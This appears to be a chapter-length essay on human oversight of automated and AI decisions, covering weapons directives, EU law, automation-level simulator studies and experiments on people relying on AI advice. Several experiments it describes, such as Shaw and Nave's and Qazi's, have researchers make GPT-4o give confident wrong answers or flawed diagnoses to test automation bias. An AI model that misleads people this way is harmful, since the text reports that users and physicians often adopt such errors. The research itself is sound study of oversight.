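The US military uses its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

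The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects rather than people. These defensive weapons are presumably exempt because a person would be too slow to approve each shot. Supervision can fail, though, as it did in 2003 when the Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft despite its human operators.

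The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the directive. Some flexibility is reasonable, because intercepting a missile at sea requires less judgment than attacking a truck in a town. But a designer can't learn from the word alone whether a particular weapon allows too little human judgment.

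Other parts of the directive are more specific and resemble the philosophers' two conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. This requirement is a form of tracking. The services must also train operators and commanders in what the weapon can and can't do, which helps with tracing.

The boundary between the two classes of weapon is still hard to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think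 tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the stages where an AI can influence a decision before an operator sees it.

These rules may change. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is closer to effective control than "appropriate judgment" is. The same month, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under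 human authority.

### The levels each test would allow

None of these tests uses the ten-level scale, so the table gives an interpretation, based on the 2000 wording.

| Test | Levels allowed | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | No fixed limit, though level 10 would be hard to justify | Even level 5 fails if nobody understands the system and accepts responsibility |
| GDPR Article 22, for significant decisions | 1 to 5 | Higher levels need one of the three exceptions, and so may lower ones if people nearly always follow the machine |
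| AI Act Article 14, for high-risk systems | 1 to 7 | People must be able to reverse the output or stop the system; levels 8 and 9 hide too much from them |
| Directive 3000.09, for attacking targets | 1 to 5 without senior review, and 6 for some defences | Higher levels need senior approval twice and must still allow appropriate judgment |

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act differ most over vetoes, where a machine's decision takes effect unless a person objects. Suppose a bank's computer refuses a loan unless an employee objects within an hour, and the employee never opens the file. Under Article 22, the refusal would probably count as fully automated. Article 14 could allow the same arrangement if the employee had the information and tools to intervene.

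### What the US and China said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

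This was one official's spoken account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that doesn't single out military decisions.

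Bessent's two remarks also differ in scope. The first covers all military decisions, while the second rules out autonomy only for "major" actions and might allow a ship's defences to shoot down a missile by themselves. Being "involved" could mean choosing each target, holding a veto, or switching the system on beforehand. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

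### Whether human oversight rules do harm

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that, on the evidence, people can't reliably provide the oversight required. He argues that the policies can make things worse by legitimising algorithms that agencies should perhaps not use at all. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and can blame that official when the algorithm does harm.

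Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process. If the shop were a government agency, it would have to measure how many of the agent's mistakes clerks catch before relying on its clerk's approvals.

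The argument depends on how badly people oversee algorithms, which experiments can measure and which may vary a great deal between arrangements. Green's remedy allows for this variation because it requires evidence that human oversight works, rather than abolishing oversight. The public review is its weak point, because a council that has to approve 40 algorithms in one evening may, like the clerk, approve them without checking.

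There is also a case for human review on appeal, which doesn't depend on people being good monitors. A customer who appeals has a reason to think the decision was wrong, and may bring facts that the agent never had. Instead of spending one minute on each of 1,000 refunds, the clerk could spend 20 minutes on each of 50 appeals. But appeals reveal only the errors that somebody wants to complain about, and a customer who received an undeserved refund will probably keep quiet. Appeals also come too late to help a person whom a weapon has killed.

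Another reason to require human control is dignity. Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe it is wrong for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. A milder view is that people who are denied a loan or a welfare benefit deserve a hearing from someone who can understand them. Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't refute either view, but a clerk who approves a refusal without reading the file does not provide the hearing that the second view requires.

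Human review can also provide accountability, because an injured person knows whom to hold responsible. The tracing condition helps show when it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible. A reviewer who understood the system and had the time and power to correct it should answer for the result. If a manager gave the clerk ten seconds per case and no access to the order history, the manager should answer for most of the result.

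## Simulator experiments on higher degrees of automation

People who take over from a machine need practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and they normally get both from doing the work. Bainbridge (1983), who wrote mainly about operators in industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes this work away but leaves people responsible for taking over when they need these skills most.

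The operator of a highly automated plant monitors it during normal running and takes over when conditions become abnormal. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are disturbing the process.

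The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this.

Monitoring is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible" when a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

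One remedy was to have operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator. Operators at one plant Bainbridge knew seem to have found the first remedy themselves, as they switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

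Bainbridge built this argument from earlier studies and industrial experience. It gives good reasons to expect trouble when automation fails, but it doesn't show how severe the trouble will be or whether each further step in automation makes it worse. Researchers can study both questions in a simulator. They have people do the same task with different degrees of automation, make the automation fail at a chosen moment, and measure how well people recover. They usually also ask participants to rate their mental workload. To measure situation awareness, they may freeze the simulation and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

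### Navigation, moving boxes and a robot

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and was smallest at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out a decision to passively taking one in.

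Endsley and Kaber (1999) later tested ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They used their own scale, which defines each level by who monitors the task, who generates the options, who selects one and who implements it. People and the computer share the monitoring at every level except the first and the last.

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
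|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2: Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3: Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4: Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5: Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6: Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7: Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8: Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
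| 9: Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10: Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a task in which thirty students had to eliminate boxes of different colours and sizes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that got through. There were too many boxes to catch them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for questions to test the student's awareness.

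The best level depended on what the researchers measured:

- Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made all the choices and the computer helped to carry them out.
- They let the fewest boxes through at levels 7 and 8, where the computer generated some or all of the options.
- They recovered worst from failures at levels 3 and 8, where they could queue boxes in advance.
- They had the best grasp of priorities and progress at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made the selection or shared in it.

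The last two results don't fit the explanation that automation harms recovery by lowering awareness. At level 8, students understood the task comparatively well and still recovered badly. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queueing drew their attention to future boxes and away from what was currently happening. They also think that the students who had to make every selection were too busy to keep track of the task. Bainbridge described nearly the opposite problem, in which operators have too little to do.

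Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels improve performance. I find this hard to use as advice, because "intermediate" covers almost everything from level 2 to level 8, and level 3 was among the best for output and the worst for recovery. Performance was also significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied people operating a simulated robot remotely. With more automation, people performed better in normal operation and reported less workload, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when they had to take over after a failure.

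### The lumberjack trade-off

Wickens, Onnasch and others compare this pattern to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. Their *lumberjack* model is the same trade-off that Wickens used to defend levels, and they attribute people's poorer coping after a failure to lost situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), they summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that they published with a colleague in 2014.

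The meta-analysis first ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work lowest. In all 18 experiments, the systems compared could be ranked this way.

It then ranked the conditions from best to worst, treating two as tied unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference between them.

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the result rises with every step in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. With three conditions there are three pairs, so if two agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Ties require a smaller divisor, so if the most automated condition did better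 than the other two, and those two tied, tau is 0.82.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack model predicts. They measure how consistent that direction was, not the size of the effect, so a tau of −.337 doesn't mean that people performed a third worse. An experiment in which automation delayed recovery by two seconds could get the same value as one in which it caused a crash.

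The p-value is the chance of an average at least this far from zero if automation really had no effect. Researchers usually want it below .05, and the workload result is above that. The tests were also one-tailed, so they checked only for effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which checks for effects in either direction, would double each p-value, and then only routine performance would stay below .05. One-tailed tests are defensible when the prediction was made in advance, and people had been predicting worse performance after a failure for decades, since Bainbridge. But some of the experiments found the opposite, so I consider the benefit in normal operation well established and the harm after a failure likely.

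The workload figure may also contain a sign error. The meta-analysis gives Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the boxes a tau of .80 for workload, which means that workload rose with automation. But Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the options, which it does mostly at the higher levels. If so, the average for workload should be about −.38 instead of −.24, which would support the lumberjack model more strongly. The same experiment has a tau of .60 for situation awareness, contrary to the model's prediction, and almost zero for performance after a failure.

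### Where the cost seems to rise

The meta-analysis also looked for a point at which the trade-off gets worse. In six experiments, the less automated system only helped people gather or analyse information, while the more automated one also helped them select an action. For these six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a failure. This may be because people who choose an action themselves have to think through the situation, and so are better prepared to take over.

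This boundary matches Parasuraman and colleagues' advice for air traffic control, which was to automate information handling freely but risky decisions sparingly. It also gives designers more specific guidance than "use a medium level". In the shop, it would fall between an agent that finds and summarises the order history and one that also recommends a refund.

The evidence for this boundary is thin, though. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, so the −.90 is the average of two results. The researchers also found the boundary by searching data they had already analysed, so it is more likely to be a chance pattern than if they had predicted it.

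A study of twelve professional pilots offers some support for keeping people involved even later, when an action is carried out. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots steered and monitored instruments themselves while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition, the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon. In another, it left the release to the pilot. The pilots responded faster in the instrument-monitoring task when they controlled the release, even though they had one more thing to do. This doesn't show that they would have noticed if the computer had picked the wrong target.

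### The dispute over the nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts responded differently, but only three experiments used experts, so it could easily have missed a difference.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the model with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and a valve failed to close while they worked. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness went up, their workload did not fall, and they were no worse at handling the failure.

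Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The broken valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system, whose degree of automation the experiment varied, kept working throughout. A good procedure system should help people deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more. A test of the lumberjack model would have required the procedure system to stop working, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report something important.

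This objection seems right to me. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that experienced crews can handle a fault in the plant with highly automated help, which is useful for designing a control room, but they did not show what happens when the help is wrong. A shop would make the same mistake if it tested its clerks on angry customers while the refund agent worked perfectly, and then concluded that the clerks could cope with a faulty agent.

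The second objection is about the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various readings were in the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the measure may reflect general knowledge of the plant. But that knowledge would presumably be similar in every condition, so it doesn't obviously explain why scores rose with automation.

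Wickens and colleagues also note that only eight crews went through the degrees of automation in each counterbalanced order. With so few crews, the experiment might have missed a real decline in performance after the failure. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only one side of the trade-off. The operators' ratings of how far each version of the system left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance did not get worse. I would give them some weight, since operators may sense a problem that a single valve failure doesn't reveal, but people's ratings of their own performance can be wrong.

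Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the model applies to complex work. This cannot be determined from the meta-analysis, which included too few experts, or from the nuclear study, in which the automation never failed.

### Partly automated driving

Driving studies have had many more participants, and they let researchers compare simulators with real roads. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise.

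Vasta and Biondi express each difference in standard deviations so they can combine studies that measured different things. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Difference under Level 2 | On the road and in simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | None found (0.04 lower) | No clear difference |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | No clear difference |
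| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.76 more in simulators, no clear increase on the road |

Level 2 apparently does not make driving less demanding overall, even though the car does most of the physical work. Supervising the car is also work, as Bainbridge would have expected. Drivers' own ratings leaned towards less workload under Level 2, but the difference was clear only in studies that gave them a second task in both modes. However, when drivers had to respond to a signal every few seconds, they were slightly slower under Level 2. Researchers usually read slower responses as a sign of higher workload, but boredom may also cause them.

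The result for where drivers looked is the most reliable of the three. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, but they found signs in the other two that journals had published some large effects from small studies and left out studies that found nothing. Drivers looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel and other places. Vasta and Biondi attribute this to drivers looking for something to do when supervising gets dull. That would fit with drivers' workload staying about the same, but the studies didn't test it directly.

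The gap between simulators and roads in the last row is harder to interpret. People may pick up a phone more readily in a simulator because they can't get hurt. But the simulator figure comes from only three groups of participants, and the road studies might underestimate what drivers do alone, because in many of them a researcher sat in the car or restricted phone use. Two studies found that drivers with experience of Level 2 did more side tasks when using it, which is worrying because an experiment with newcomers would miss this.

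Vasta and Biondi's results show that drivers watch the road less, which would make a late response more likely if the automation failed. But they left out studies that looked only at how drivers take back control, so their results don't test the second half of the lumberjack model, in which the automation fails.

### Staged failures and real ones

In these experiments, the researcher decides how much automation each participant gets, so if people recover more slowly from the same failure with more automation, the automation is the likely cause. On the road, drivers who switch on Level 2 may be more tired than those who don't, or may be on an easier stretch of motorway. The drawback of the experiments is that participants can't choose when to use the automation. In one of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, drivers did fewer side tasks when they could decide when to use the system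 than when researchers told them to drive manually or with automation.

Simulator experiments have shown that automation can make people worse at recovering from failures, at least when novices do fairly simple tasks. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, partly because the simulated failures are so frequent. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment had three failures in each ten-minute failure trial, a rate equal to 144 in an eight-hour shift. People who expect a failure every few minutes stay ready for one, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty of a failure that comes after six months without one.

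Short training may bias the results in the opposite direction. The students had little time to learn the task, and none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis exposed participants to an automation failure during training. Professionals who have practised handling failures might recover much better. Nobody can tell from the experiments alone whether these two biases cancel out.

Simulator experiments have tested Bainbridge's point about fading skills less than the rest of her argument. A student who has never done a job by hand has no skill to lose, and a ten-minute trial is too short for a skill to fade. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them manually, and that later operators would lack that experience. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years, with some working manually and others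 with automation.

Most of the failures were also obvious. In the experiment with the boxes, the computer stopped and the student got control, so nobody had to detect the failure. The meta-analysis defined performance after a failure as what people did once the automation had broken down completely. It instead counted following bad advice, or missing something the automation had failed to flag, as a sign of poor situation awareness.

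A complete breakdown tests only the ability to change the outcome, which is one half of effective control. If the shop's refund agent goes offline, the clerk finds a queue of customers and has to remember how to handle their requests, but doesn't have to spot a mistake in a recommendation.

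## Experiments in which AI advises and people decide

A clerk can lose control of refunds even when nothing breaks down, by accepting the agent's mistakes. Researchers study this with an AI that is sometimes wrong. In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researcher knows the correct answer, so they can tell whether the advice made the person's answer better or worse. Participants have full decision authority, since the advice changes nothing unless they adopt it.

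Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on experiments in which AI advises and people decide. In 20 of them, people gave a first answer before they saw the advice. *Over-reliance*, a form of automation bias, means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. People rely on an AI *appropriately* if they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act accordingly.

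### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose the shop's agent recommends whether to grant each of 100 refund claims and gets 80 right. The clerk agrees with 80 of the recommendations. Each claim either deserves a refund or doesn't, so the clerk is right whenever they reject a wrong recommendation.

| Recommendations the clerk accepts | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Clerk's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
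| All 80 right ones and no wrong ones | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones | 100% | 25% | 60% |

The agreement rate is 80% in every row. A clerk who accepted all the AI's advice without reading it would be right 80% of the time, more often than the clerks in the last two rows.

Even the over-reliance rate can be misleading, because a clerk who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers therefore ask for the clerk's answer before showing the agent's. Suppose the clerk's first answer is wrong and the agent's is right on 20 claims, and the clerk switches to the agent's answer on 12 of them. On another 10 claims, the clerk's first answer is right and the agent's is wrong, and the clerk switches on 6. The clerk switches 60% of the time in both cases, and so shows no ability to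 tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Other common measures show how much people follow the AI's advice, but not whether they were right to. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. If the clerk first offers a partial refund of $20, the agent recommends $60 and the clerk settles on $30, the clerk has moved $10 out of a possible $40, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

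### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to let one of them do the job. The comparison with people alone still matters where the law or safety requires a person to decide.

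The pairs did 0.27 worse than the better party alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks rested on only 34 results and could have been chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts the AI can take over, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks between the two answers.

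It also mattered who was better alone. Pairs beat both parties by 0.46 when the person was the better one, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast well:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

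Vaccaro and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that when the AI is much better than the person, the person has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new papers on generative AI and extracts their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Without outlying experiments, the second difference was 0.20.

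The second comparison is much less certain than the first, because fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The agents may also have misread papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, though an auditing model from another company found no wrong numbers in another 30. The best reason to believe the result is that two sets of experiments with little overlap, on different technology, showed the same pattern.

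Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the evidence on dividing cases between them, but the experiments' designs were not assigned at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

### People who adopt wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when the advice is wrong, which an average over hundreds of experiments doesn't show. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, who answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A similar question would be, "If a kettle and its lid cost $110 together, and the kettle costs $100 more than the lid, how much does the lid cost?" Many people say $10, but the answer is $5.

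In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

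In Shaw and Nave's study, people who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People who could consult an AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include questions on which they didn't consult it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

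The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the AI did. The planted answers were mistakes that people often make by themselves, so some participants who "followed" the AI would have been wrong anyway. They can't be identified because nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the AI scored about 51%, slightly above both people alone and an AI that was wrong half the time. But they were overconfident. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for people working alone, and it did not clearly fall among those who had received more wrong answers.

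Across the three experiments, people were better at resisting wrong answers if they trusted AI less, scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, or said they enjoyed thinking hard. These are correlations, so persuading people to distrust AI might not have the same effect. It could also make them reject more right answers.

Physicians with training in AI made similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants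 in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. Every physician had access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. They had also all taken the course, which didn't fully protect them from the errors but may have helped.

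Experience partly protects people against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

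### When overriding the AI lowers accuracy

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode AI advice too often, the opposite error to automation bias. With advice from GPT-5.1, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. The researchers chose the listings so that exactly 75% of the AI's advice was right.

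Participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of their decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, or about two correct recommendations for each wrong one. Their accuracy was about 64%, which is 11 percentage points lower than if they had accepted all the advice.

Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, 20.8 per 100 decisions against 15.3. Participants were more likely to accept wrong advice (61%) than to reject right advice (28%), but they received three times as much right advice as wrong advice.

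The formula for when approval is worthwhile also shows when overriding the AI is, if we ignore the resources spent on review and count every error equally. In a yes-or-no task, people beat the AI only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject right advice. The ratio must exceed nine if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. The ratio was 1.4 for the participants judging car prices. It was 2.8 for those in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, on the questions where they consulted the AI. That was high enough for an AI that was wrong half the time, but would fall just short for one that was right 75% of the time.

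As models become more accurate, people must get better at telling mistakes from sound recommendations to keep improving the results. A clerk who rejects 40% of the agent's mistakes and 2.5% of its sound recommendations is 16 times as likely to reject a mistake as a sound recommendation. This clerk improves the results if the agent is right 90% of the time but makes them worse if it is right 99% of the time. If paying a fraudulent claim costs the shop far more than delaying an honest one, the clerk should reject more claims than these ratios suggest.

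Under-reliance appears in other settings too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Some strong teams ignored the AI too much, while some weak ones followed it too much. Teams missed correct advice much more often, 64.5% of the time, when an AI agreed with their wrong answer.

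People may also fail to get good advice from the AI. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians had to write their own prompts, so some may have asked narrow questions and never seen the right diagnosis, while others may have seen it and rejected it.

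### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations did not clearly help people reject wrong advice in the car-price experiment, although a bad reason should be easier to notice than a bad answer. Half of the participants saw explanations with the advice. They accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% among those who saw no explanations. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

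Their overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points, but people could have gained nearly that much by accepting more of all advice, right or wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accepting five percentage points more of its advice would gain them 0.75 × 5 points and lose them 0.25 × 5 points, for a net gain of 2.5 points. A study that measured only accuracy would have counted the explanations as a success, even though explanations that work this way would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong more often than right.

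Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted more right advice but rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, people's decisions barely changed. This is a reason to be cautious about showing a clerk several checks by the same model, because they may all share one mistake.

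Explanations seemed to help professionals more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over a plain diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses, which resembles how doctors normally work, did not clearly improve on working without help.

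In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone. The reasoning therefore didn't obviously make them more critical, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists correct the model's errors. When the model gave a list of suggestions and the first was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time.

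Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made it more accurate: it got 16 of the 20 cases right (80%), compared with 15 (75%) when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers compared only the cases on which the model was equally accurate in every format. That comparison left out cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so it too leaves open whether the format itself helped.

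The two large syntheses by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 synthesis found no significant effect, but the 2026 one found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its advice. The car-price experiment suggests how both findings could be compatible with people being poor at spotting the AI's errors, since more persuasive advice improves people's results whenever the AI is better than they are.

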